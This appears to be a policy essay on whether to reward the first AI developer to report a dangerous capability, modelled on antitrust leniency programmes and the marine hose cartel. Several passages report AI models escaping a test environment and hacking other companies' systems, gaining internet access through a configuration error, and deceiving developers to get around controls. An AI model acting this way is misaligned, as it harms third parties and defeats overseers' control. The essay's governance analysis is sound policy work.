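# Rewarding the First AI Developer to Report a Dangerous Capability

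## Why would an AI developer keep quiet about a dangerous capability?

A first-to-report reward is a possible tool for governing AI. The first company to tell an authority that one of its AI models can do something seriously dangerous, such as materially helping someone to build a weapon, would receive a benefit that later reporters would not. The idea comes from antitrust law, where authorities waive penalties for the first member of a cartel to confess. One reason to try something similar with AI is that a developer usually learns what its model can do before anyone else does, and it may expect the news to bring restrictions on its own work.

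### Findings, accidents and incidents

Developers find dangerous capabilities mostly by testing for them. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software or planning steps towards a biological weapon, and try to draw out its best performance. A model "fails" when it does the dangerous task well. Some developers run these tests themselves and some bring in outsiders. Alaga and Schuett recounted in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The team concluded that none of the models had the dangerous capabilities it was testing for.

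A capability finding is evidence from testing that a model can do something seriously dangerous. OpenAI had one in August 2026, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The finding was preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, may meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI had measured what Astra could do, and Astra had not attacked anyone.

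A few weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That was a security incident, which is an intrusion into systems without permission. An accident is harm that nobody intended. A rule breach is conduct that violates a law, a contract or a public promise, such as skipping an evaluation that the developer had promised to run. A capability finding requires none of these. The model may have stayed inside its test environment, the staff may have followed every procedure, and the harm may never happen.

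Tests can also show that a model is inclined to misbehave, which is different from what it can do. In late September OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

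These distinctions affect how easily a company can keep a secret. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines, and the victim has strong reasons to disclose it. Only the tester has a record of a test result, so if the developer ran the evaluation in-house, a few employees may be the only people who know.

The developer fears the trigger, a rule under which a reported capability finding brings restrictions into force. The rule need not come from a government. After OpenAI reached its view of Astra on 7 August, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and it now applies its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Eleven days after the finding, a significant number of research workloads had yet to move into more secure environments.

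### When one developer's finding stops the others

Alaga and Schuett, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what should happen once somebody does find a dangerous capability. Their answer is the clearest proposal in which one developer's finding also stops its rivals. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors evaluate frontier models, those close to or beyond the most capable in existence, for dangerous capabilities.
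2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses further training of that model. It also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery, and they pause their own similar work too.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
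5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would halt training and restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which is impossible once a company has released a model for anyone to download. Alaga and Schuett suggest that, before developers resume, a model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed.

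Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of running the scheme, and some make it easier than others for a developer to keep quiet. If pausing is voluntary, only public pressure and the risk of a whistleblower discourage a developer from hiding a failed test. Under a contract among developers, the one whose model fails must notify the rest, but the companies police the contract themselves. A single auditor working for several developers would run the tests and report failures directly, so developers couldn't withhold the results for any model the auditor sees. Under legislation, a developer would have to commission an outside audit and notify a regulator immediately, or face fines. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising option in the near term and wanted legal requirements eventually.

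The scheme sets no danger threshold and does not define which models count as "similar". Its designers acknowledged that its benefits are plausible but have no empirical evidence behind them, and that coordination among competitors might violate antitrust law. Still, the third step changes the incentives for reporting, because it brings the restriction closer to applying to every developer on the same terms. Without that step, the honest developer stops while its rivals carry on.

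### What a reporter stands to lose

The most visible cost is lost revenue. A model on hold earns nothing, and Alaga and Schuett wrote that a pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars. Investors may also object and could threaten to take their money elsewhere.

Relative loss, the ground a developer gives up to its rivals, is a separate concern and may matter more. If two companies both stop for six weeks, they forgo revenue but keep their places, whereas a company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and the lead in research to a rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears to have had this in mind in September 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he told employees about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach.

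Legal risk is another reason to keep quiet. A written finding records what the company knew and when. If somebody later uses the model to cause harm, a claimant's lawyer will want that record, since liability for negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Regulators could act sooner. Alaga and Schuett thought it plausible that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would step in if it learned that a model had failed its evaluations. Contracts and public commitments can also give rise to claims.

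Reporting a dangerous capability could help or hurt a developer's reputation, and the developer cannot count on it helping. A headline saying that a company's model can help build a weapon is unlikely to mention that the company found this out by being careful. Rivals that ran weaker tests, or none, avoid such headlines. Alaga and Schuett expected developers to hesitate to publish results for this reason, and also feared that public debate about the results might become political.

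Finally, a developer may keep quiet because a report would reveal to other developers that the capability is within reach, and perhaps roughly what kind of model reaches it. This is often valuable in research, because a team that knows a result is possible has more reason to try for it. Under the coordinated pausing scheme, developers are asked to withhold related research so that others cannot quickly build models with the same capability. A confidential report to an authority reveals less than a public one, but it still gives something away, particularly if the authority must then explain to rivals why they have to stop.

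### Two delays in 2026

Two companies have recently shown that stopping has drawbacks, or at least that they believe it does. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the cause was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

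Anthropic followed on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the company mostly stands to lose future revenue and ground to competitors.

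In an essay passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. In August, OpenAI wrote of its earlier slowdown that new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers both the September and the November decisions and notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

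These admissions deserve some skepticism, because a company that wants to be known as responsible has an interest in describing its sacrifices as large, and neither company put a figure on its loss. Amodei (2026) wrote in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

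Neither delay was a response to a capability finding. OpenAI stopped after an incident, and Anthropic said that it acted without one. The delays are evidence about what a developer loses by stopping, which a trigger would require, but they provide little evidence about what it loses by reporting a dangerous capability.

### What a reporter gains without a reward

Disclosure can also be a sensible choice, and OpenAI chose it. A White House official told reporters that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This one case does not show how common disclosure is, because developers that stay silent do not appear in the news.

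A developer that reports a dangerous capability may gain trust, because regulators are more likely to believe a company's next safety claim if its last one went against its own interest. Amodei argues that responsible practices also help a company recruit. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in, which would lead rival companies to overestimate how much it attracts recruits.

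A company that reports early may also influence the rules, because the authority will have that company's evidence when it writes its first threshold and will probably consult its staff. The third gain is practical help. An outside auditor may be better able than the developer to work out why a model failed, and a government that hears early can warn the operators of power grids or hospitals before anyone else has a comparable model.

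Most of that last benefit goes to the grid and the hospital. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same imbalance in preparations for AI emergencies generally, where companies systematically invest too little because the benefits are diffuse and the costs are concentrated. A capability report fits this pattern well, since one company bears the costs while everybody becomes a little safer.

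### The reporting gap

The result is a reporting gap, in which developers have information about dangerous capabilities that governments need and several reasons not to share it. Vague definitions widen the gap. A company that cannot tell whether a result counts as dangerous may report everything, for fear of liability if it leaves something out, and overwhelm the officials who have to read the reports. Or it may report nothing, for fear that its report will fall outside whatever legal protection exists.

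In the United States, the gap has narrowed unevenly. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A capability finding can reach officials through these summaries, but they arrive on a schedule and not as an alert.

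Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. Their access makes it harder for a company to hide a finding. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But a company can withdraw voluntary measures, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

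Simple algebra can illustrate how a reward might change the developer's decision. Let C be everything the developer loses by reporting, and B what it gains from reporting without a reward. Let p be the chance that the finding comes out anyway, and S everything the developer loses if it does, including through later restrictions. The developer does better by staying quiet when C − B is greater than p × S. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 100, B is 30, S is 200 and p is one in five. Reporting then means a net loss of 70, while silence means an expected loss of 40, so a reward worth more than 30 would change the decision. Better protection for whistleblowers could change it without a reward by raising p above 35%. A rule that made rivals stop too could also change it by lowering C.

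These quantities are all hard to measure. A reward would also go to some developers that would have reported anyway, and one large enough to motivate developers could lead some to exaggerate their findings. Can a reward for being first give developers enough reason to report, and how much would it cost?

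## How does antitrust leniency get a cartel member to confess first?

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or share out customers. Like a developer with a worrying test result, each member has information that the authorities need and may expect to suffer for handing it over. Leniency waives or cuts penalties for a member that confesses and cooperates. Antitrust authorities usually give the first company to come forward much more leniency than the second. They use this gap, called the first-in advantage, to make members distrust each other.

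### Who qualifies in the United States

The US Department of Justice sets out its leniency rules in *7-3.000*, the chapter on antitrust crimes in its manual for prosecutors. The Department's Antitrust Division offers leniency to companies and individuals that report their own part in a criminal conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Only one company per conspiracy can receive leniency.

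A company that comes forward before the Division has begun an investigation can apply for Type A leniency, which has six conditions:

- The Division has not heard about the conspiracy from anyone else.
- The company reported the conspiracy promptly after discovering it.
- It confesses fully, and the confession comes from the company itself and not just from a few of its staff.
- It cooperates truthfully and completely throughout the investigation.
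- It does its best to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme.
- It did not coerce anyone into taking part, and it clearly was not the leader or originator.

In return, the Division brings no criminal charges against the company, or against current directors, officers and employees who cooperate. Protecting staff may matter as much as protecting the company, because American courts send price fixers to prison and the executives who decide whether to confess may be at risk themselves.

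Type B leniency is for a company that does not qualify for Type A, usually because an investigation has already begun. It is available only while the Division lacks evidence that would probably convict the company. The Division must also decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, considering the company's role, its criminal history and when it applied. Unlike under Type A, protection for the company's staff is not guaranteed. Individuals can also apply on their own, so a company risks being reported by its employees as well as by its partners in the cartel.

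The second company to come forward gets no leniency. It can plead guilty, cooperate and hope that prosecutors recommend a smaller fine. But outside the leniency policy, the Antitrust Division agrees to protect a company's executives only in extraordinary circumstances.

### From marker to final letter

A company that suspects its employees of taking part in a cartel rarely has all the facts at first. Its lawyers may need months to interview staff and read old emails, and another member could confess in the meantime. The Division therefore issues markers, which are time-stamped places in the queue. An applicant can get a marker with limited evidence but keeps it only by providing fuller evidence by a deadline.

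To get a marker, the applicant must give its name, report that it has found some evidence of a criminal violation, and describe the general nature of the conduct. It must also identify the product or industry specifically enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. While one company holds the marker, no other company can get one for the same conspiracy.

Once the applicant has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The company then has to provide evidence of the violation and show that it meets all the criteria. It normally receives a final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended. This may take years, so the company has a reason to keep cooperating even though it secured its place early.

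### Relief from treble damages

Customers can still sue a cartel member that prosecutors have agreed not to charge. In the United States, a cartel's victims can claim three times what they lost (treble damages) and collect the whole amount from any one member. A confession makes such a claim easier to prove, so confessing could cost a company more than the criminal fine would have.

Congress reduced this risk in 2004 with ACPERA. Under this law, a leniency recipient that cooperates satisfactorily with the claimants owes only the actual damages on its own sales. Suppose five companies each overcharged their customers by $10 million. Any one of them could face a claim for $150 million, but the leniency recipient would owe $10 million. The second company to confess doesn't get this relief, so the advantage of confessing first is much larger than it would be under the criminal rules alone.

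### The reforms of 1993 and 2022

The Division has had a leniency policy since 1978, but for the first fifteen years it received only about one application a year, and none exposed an international or large domestic cartel. These figures come from *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010), by Scott Hammond, who in 2010 was the Division's deputy head for criminal enforcement.

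In August 1993 the Division made leniency automatic for a qualifying company if no investigation was under way, and possible even after one had started. Officers, directors and employees who came forward with the company and cooperated would also escape prosecution. The rate of applications then rose nearly twentyfold. Companies paid more than $5 billion in US antitrust fines between fiscal year 1996 and Hammond's speech in 2010, over 90% of it from investigations that leniency applicants had assisted.

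Hammond credits the reform for the increase in applications, but penalties were rising too. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and courts could go higher if the cartel's gains or its victims' losses were large enough. The average corporate fine in fiscal year 1991 was a little under $320,000. In 1999 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million for leading a cartel in vitamins. Larger fines make immunity more valuable, so they probably account for some of the increase.

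Hammond argues that a leniency programme cannot work without severe sanctions, a high perceived risk of detection, and rules clear enough for a company to predict how the authority will treat it. The 1993 reform mostly contributed clear rules. Severe sanctions are the hardest of the three to reproduce for an AI developer that has broken no law.

The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* announced the promptness condition in April 2022. The 1993 rules required a company to end the illegal activity promptly after discovering it, but not to report it at once, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' notes to clients. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, said that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed" does not deserve leniency. The condition gives a company that has just found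 a cartel a reason to report it quickly. But it could discourage a company that has already hesitated for a year from reporting, because that company may now doubt that it qualifies.

### Europe's sliding scale

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also gives the first company full immunity from fines, but it rewards later arrivals too. Under its 2006 rules, the next company to bring evidence of significant added value can have its fine cut by 30% to 50%, the one after that by 20% to 30%, and any others by up to 20%. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recounts how MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of truck makers. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that reflected when and how much they cooperated. These reductions help the Commission collect evidence from several members, but they also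 reduce what a company loses by not confessing first. The Commission cannot imprison anyone, so its immunity covers only fines on companies.

### The marine hose cartel

Marine hose is flexible rubber hose that carries oil between tankers and storage facilities. From at least 1986, Bridgestone, Yokohama, Dunlop, Trelleborg, Parker ITR and Manuli fixed its price and shared out the market. According to the Department of Justice's *Eight Executives Arrested on Charges of Conspiring to Rig Bids, Fix Prices* (2007), the manufacturers told a British consultant, Peter Whittle, about upcoming jobs, and he chose which of them would win. Each paid him about $50,000 a year. They called the cartel "the club" and allegedly kept minutes of its meetings.

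Yokohama was the company that confessed. In a statement reproduced in the European Rubber Journal's *EC fines Marine Hose makers a total of Euro 131 million*, it said that an internal investigation in autumn 2006 had discovered its involvement. The General Court's *Trelleborg Industrie SAS and Trelleborg AB v European Commission* (2013) dates its application for immunity to 20 December 2006, when the American, British and Japanese authorities were also starting to investigate. The European Rubber Journal's *Yokohama blew whistle in marine hose case* cites a Japanese newspaper report that Yokohama won immunity in Japan, the United States and Europe.

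The authorities used the information to gather better evidence before making any arrests. On 1 May 2007 the cartel met in a Houston hotel, where the FBI had hidden cameras and microphones. Prosecutors watched from the room next door, one of them recalls in the New York State Bar Association's *Antitrust Podcast Details Landmark Prosecution of Cartel Enterprise* (2023). Whittle opened the meeting by going over how the conspiracy worked and why it should continue. Agents arrested eight executives the next day, while European authorities searched company offices.

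Three more companies then applied to the Commission for leniency. The European Commission's *Commission fines marine hose producers € 131 million* (2009) gives the results:

| Company | Applied for leniency | Reduction | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | 20 December 2006 | 100% | None |
| Manuli | 4 May 2007 | 30% | €4.9 million |
| Parker ITR | 17 July 2007 | None | €25.61 million |
| Bridgestone | 7 December 2007 | None | €58.5 million |
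| Trelleborg | No application | None | €24.5 million |
| Dunlop | No application | None | €18 million |

Yokohama avoided a fine of €14.4 million. With a 30% reduction like Manuli's, it would have owed about €10.1 million, so coming first instead of second saved it that much in Europe. Parker ITR and Bridgestone applied too late to get any reduction, presumably because the Commission already had most of what they could offer. The Commission increased both companies' fines by 30% because they had led the cartel.

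In the United States, Dunlop, Manuli, Trelleborg and Parker ITR faced criminal fines totalling $12.33 million by February 2010, according to Akin Gump's *A Fourth Corporation is Prosecuted in DOJ’s International Marine Hose Cartel Investigation* (2010). Bridgestone later agreed to pay a $28 million fine, which also covered its bribery of officials in Latin America, according to the Department of Justice's *Bridgestone Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty to Participating in Conspiracies*. The Department still recommended a substantially reduced fine for Bridgestone because it cooperated. Nine individuals received prison sentences totalling 4,557 days.

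Leniency clearly helped convict the members of this cartel. It is less clear that fear of a partner's confession made Yokohama come forward. By then, the reformed American policy had been in force for thirteen years without ending the cartel. In explaining its decision, Yokohama mentioned an internal investigation but not its partners. A more obvious race began after the raids, when Manuli applied for leniency within two days.

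### Why a member might confess

*Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models companies that decide whether to collude and then, if an antitrust authority investigates them, whether to confess. In the model, leniency lowers the fine a company expects to pay, which makes joining a cartel more attractive, but it also helps an authority with limited resources convict more cartels and end them sooner.

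Motta and Polo concluded that leniency should remain available after an investigation has opened. In their model, a company that was willing to join the cartel has no new reason to confess until an investigation opens. This supports the part of the 1993 reform that let companies apply at that stage.

*Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo, 2004) focuses more on how leniency could stop cartels from forming. A "moderate" programme, which only reduces or cancels the reporter's own fine, can undermine trust between members. It protects a member that cheats on the cartel from both the authority's fine and punishment by its former partners, and it makes joining a cartel riskier because any partner might do the same.

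A "courageous" programme goes further and pays the first reporter the fines that the other members owe. Spagnolo showed that an optimal version of this policy could deter cartels completely with finite fines. The money for the reward comes from the offenders, not taxpayers. He acknowledged that the programmes in use were moderate. A large reward could also tempt a company to invent or exaggerate a cartel, and it can be paid only if there are other offenders to fine.

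In *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms Have Private Information*, Harrington (2013) modeled a cartel in which each member has its own private impression of how strong the authority's case is. A member may confess because it expects the authority to convict it anyway (Harrington's "prosecution effect") or because it expects another member to confess first (his "pre-emption effect"). The pre-emption effect can lead a member to confess even when it thinks the case is weak, provided it suspects that another member thinks it is strong.

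Even a slight suspicion that another member will confess can be enough to make a cartel member confess first. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a cartel has two members and each would pay a fine of 100 if convicted. Without a confession, the authority has a one in five chance of convicting them. The cartel's future profits are worth 30 to each member, and a confession would end those profits.

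If a member is sure that its partner will stay silent, it stays silent too, because silence costs it an expected 20 in fines and confession costs it 30 in lost profits. If it is sure that its partner will confess, it loses those profits whatever it does. It then does better to confess, because staying silent costs 100, while confessing at the same time as its partner gives it an even chance of coming first and an expected fine of 50.

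Let r be the chance that the partner confesses. Confessing is better when 50r is greater than 10(1 − r), or when r is above one in six. The authority's evidence has not changed, and the partner can do the same calculation.

Now suppose that the member that confesses second gets 30% off its fine, as Manuli did. It then pays 70, so hurrying saves only 35, and confessing is the better choice only if r is above 22%. With 50% off, r has to be above 29%. Spagnolo's reward, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to confess. If the first to confess receives its partner's fine of 100, it comes out 70 ahead after losing its share of the cartel's profits, so it has reason to confess even if it completely trusts its partner to stay silent.

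Authorities therefore have a real choice about how much to offer the second reporter. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) studied policies in which each offender's penalty reduction depends on the order of reporting. They had in mind one-off group offences such as insider trading, where there is no continuing cartel to protect. They found that giving earlier reporters larger reductions can create a race to report, which speeds detection and strengthens deterrence. In *Optimal Leniency Programs in Antitrust*, Pinna concluded that the best number of companies to reward differs between authorities and markets, because authorities differ in their chances of winning a conviction. On this view, the American and European systems could both be sensible.

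### Evidence from prosecutions and experiments

These ideas are hard to test, mainly because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. If an authority finds more cartels after introducing leniency, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be more to find. If it finds fewer, the policy may have failed, or it may have deterred firms from forming cartels.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, got around this by looking at the timing of discoveries. A policy that improves detection should produce a jump in discoveries soon after it starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels remain. Miller found this pattern in the criminal charges that the Department of Justice filed against cartels over about twenty years, before and after the 1993 reform. Using a model of how cartels form and break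 up, he estimated that the reform lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the Division detected them by 62%.

These effects are large, and better detection alone does not easily explain the rise followed by a fall. But the reform applied to the whole country at once, so Miller had no similar companies outside the policy to compare. The growth in fines during the 1990s would also have deterred cartels. The percentages depend on his model describing undetected cartels reasonably well.

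Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because researchers can see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), pairs of participants acted as competing sellers who repeatedly set prices and could agree to fix them. The researchers varied whether a cartel risked a fine, whether a participant who reported it escaped the fine, and whether that participant also received a reward.

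In a laboratory experiment, fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but prices rose in those that remained. Some participants reported partners who had undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and the threat of being reported helped deter undercutting. Leniency deterred more cartels, but those that survived became more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when participants received a reward for reporting. The result favours Spagnolo's proposal over ordinary leniency, but the participants risked only small sums and did not face prison or years of lawsuits.

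### Confessions that come late

In practice, companies do not always hurry to confess. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Gärtner and Zhou (2012) studied European Commission cartel decisions issued over sixteen years and found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. In those cases leniency came too late to end the cartel, but it helped the Commission punish it, which may still deter others and help victims claim damages.

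The delays don't fit well with the theory that cartel members race to confess. A former member has no cartel profits left to protect, so if it seriously feared that a partner would confess, it should have gone to the Commission immediately. Perhaps it thought nobody was investigating. However, the sample contains only cartels that the Commission eventually caught, so it misses any that leniency prevented.

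Many applications also arrive after an investigation has begun, as Manuli's did. Official statistics tend to combine these with confessions that reveal an unknown cartel. Hammond, for example, reported that more than half of the Division's roughly 50 open international investigations "were initiated, or are being advanced" by information from a leniency applicant. Both kinds of application help an authority, but leniency uncovers a secret cartel only when the application starts the investigation. In his review *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo described the empirical and experimental evidence on leniency as scarce, though he noted that a growing number of economists were studying how the programmes work, beyond counting cartels and fines.

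### The fall in applications

By 2022, American companies were using leniency less than they had five to ten years earlier, according to JD Supra's *Updates to DOJ Leniency Policy Further Complicate Decisions to Seek Antitrust Immunity*. Some defence lawyers blamed the burdens and uncertainties of the programme and of ACPERA. Another JD Supra note reports that fines had also been falling for several years and that the Antitrust Division revised its leniency policy in 2022 partly to revive the programme.

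Fewer applications could mean that leniency has deterred cartels, as Miller's results would suggest, or that companies which find a cartel now prefer to end it quietly. The lawyers' complaints support the second explanation, although lawyers who represent applicants have an interest in easier terms. Confessing may be more burdensome in international cases, since more than 50 jurisdictions had leniency programmes by 2010 and a company that confesses in one may have to confess in several.

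Companies still come forward, at least in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the battery makers Exide, FET and Rombat and their trade association about €72 million in total for a long-running car-battery cartel, according to Batteries International's *EU fines lead battery firms, EUROBAT, over price-fixing* (2025). Clarios, which also took part, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

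## What remains of the first-in advantage when nobody has done wrong?

Antitrust leniency works because cartel members are guilty, hold evidence against one another and fear that a partner will confess first. The second confession is also worth much less to the authority than the first. A developer that finds a dangerous capability differs from a cartel member in all of these respects, and most of the differences give it less reason to hurry to report.

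### No offence, and often no duty to report

Training a model that turns out to be able to help someone build a weapon is not normally an offence, so there is no penalty to waive. The developer may not have to tell anyone at once, because the urgent reporting duties in recent legislation cover incidents rather than test results.

One example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill that would require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Department of Commerce. California's SB 53 uses the same term. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The table compares the bill with SB 53, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has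 them can run the model.

| Event | FRONTIER Act (bill) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
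| A test shows that a model could help build a weapon | Not listed | Not listed |
| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |

Both texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon. But the risk is not a reportable incident until harm results.

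In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary on the bill by a non-lawyer, interprets any such escape as a loss of control, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or injured, which is unusual in a computer break-in. OpenAI's August finding about Astra involved no theft, harm or escape, so neither the bill nor SB 53 would have required an incident report.

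One reason California's legislators gave for incident reporting is that it helps the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But their definition of an incident does not include the emergence of such a capability.

Findings can still reach officials by slower routes. Under both texts, a large developer must disclose its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and must normally send officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer that makes a finding the day after it sends a summary could therefore wait nearly three months to report it, as long as it doesn't release the model.

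The FRONTIER Act would add a faster route to disclosure for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Canary Institute estimates that about five developers meet these thresholds. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce if a new capability undermined its earlier conclusion that the developer was managing its risks acceptably. Because the verifier would make this report, staying silent would be riskier for the developer whatever its rivals did.

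The bill is not law; in early September it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it does not appear to have moved since. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month, Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted to add language on containing models, in response to the July hack. That language would probably cover escapes but leave capability findings off the list.

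If the bill passes, states might not be able to fill the gap, because it would bar them from placing new duties on developers to report events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. Scott Peters, another sponsor, presented uniform national standards as a strength of the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

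### Could a legislature create a penalty to waive?

Congress could add capability findings to the list of reportable events and fine developers that hide them. The bill caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million a day. At that rate, hiding a finding for 90 days would cost a developer up to $90 million, or an expected $9 million at most if the chance of getting caught were one in ten. That is small compared with the cost of a pause, which Alaga and Schuett thought might be billions. A much larger fine could work, but it would enforce an ordinary reporting duty. Every developer that reported on time would avoid the fine, so being first would bring no advantage.

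In aviation, people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always qualify for immunity from discipline, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and they do not have to be the first to report. But the immunity is an incentive only if they could otherwise be disciplined.

Exempting the first AI developer to report from the resulting restriction would defeat the purpose, because the model that prompted the report would stay in use. By contrast, the marine hose cartel ended even though the European Commission cancelled Yokohama's fine. The reward for an AI developer therefore has to be something else. Spagnolo proposed funding rewards in cartel cases from the other offenders' fines, but that isn't possible here because there are no offenders.

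### What rivals know about each other

Cartel members know their partners are guilty because they attended the same meetings. Developers, by contrast, know their own test results and can only guess at anyone else's. A developer's report describes its own model and is not evidence against a rival.

A report can still hurt the rival if it triggers a restriction that applies to every developer on the same terms. A developer that stayed silent would then face the same restriction as the one that reported, but without the reward. Cartel members are in danger from a partner's confession because they conspired, whereas the authority has to create the equivalent danger for AI developers by writing the rule this way.

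Later capability reports also keep more of the first one's value than later confessions do, because a second confession mostly repeats the first. A second report can show that the first result was not a quirk of one model or test, and that stopping a single developer will not contain the danger. But the first warning matters most to a hospital that needs to secure its computers.

An authority may not need to reward the second report. The U.S. House bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of any of the largest developers at any time, including to monitor significant changes in risk. Once one company has described what to look for, officials could have the others tested. This is a reasonable argument for rewarding only the first reporter.

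### When does reporting pay?

Simple algebra can illustrate how a symmetric restriction changes the developer's decision. Let c be this developer's loss from the restriction, q the chance that someone else reports if this developer stays silent, and R the reward for reporting first. The simplifying assumptions are that a report always brings the restriction, that a developer that decides to report will be first, and that nobody punishes silence.

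If the developer reports, it receives R and loses c. If it stays silent, it loses c only if someone else reports, so its expected loss is qc. Reporting is at least as good as silence when

R − c ≥ −qc, which is the same as R ≥ (1 − q)c.

Suppose the loss c is 100 and q is the probability that a rival reports. The reward must be at least 80 when q is 0.2, but only 20 when q is 0.8. It only has to cover the loss the developer could expect to avoid by keeping quiet, which is small when a rival is likely to report.

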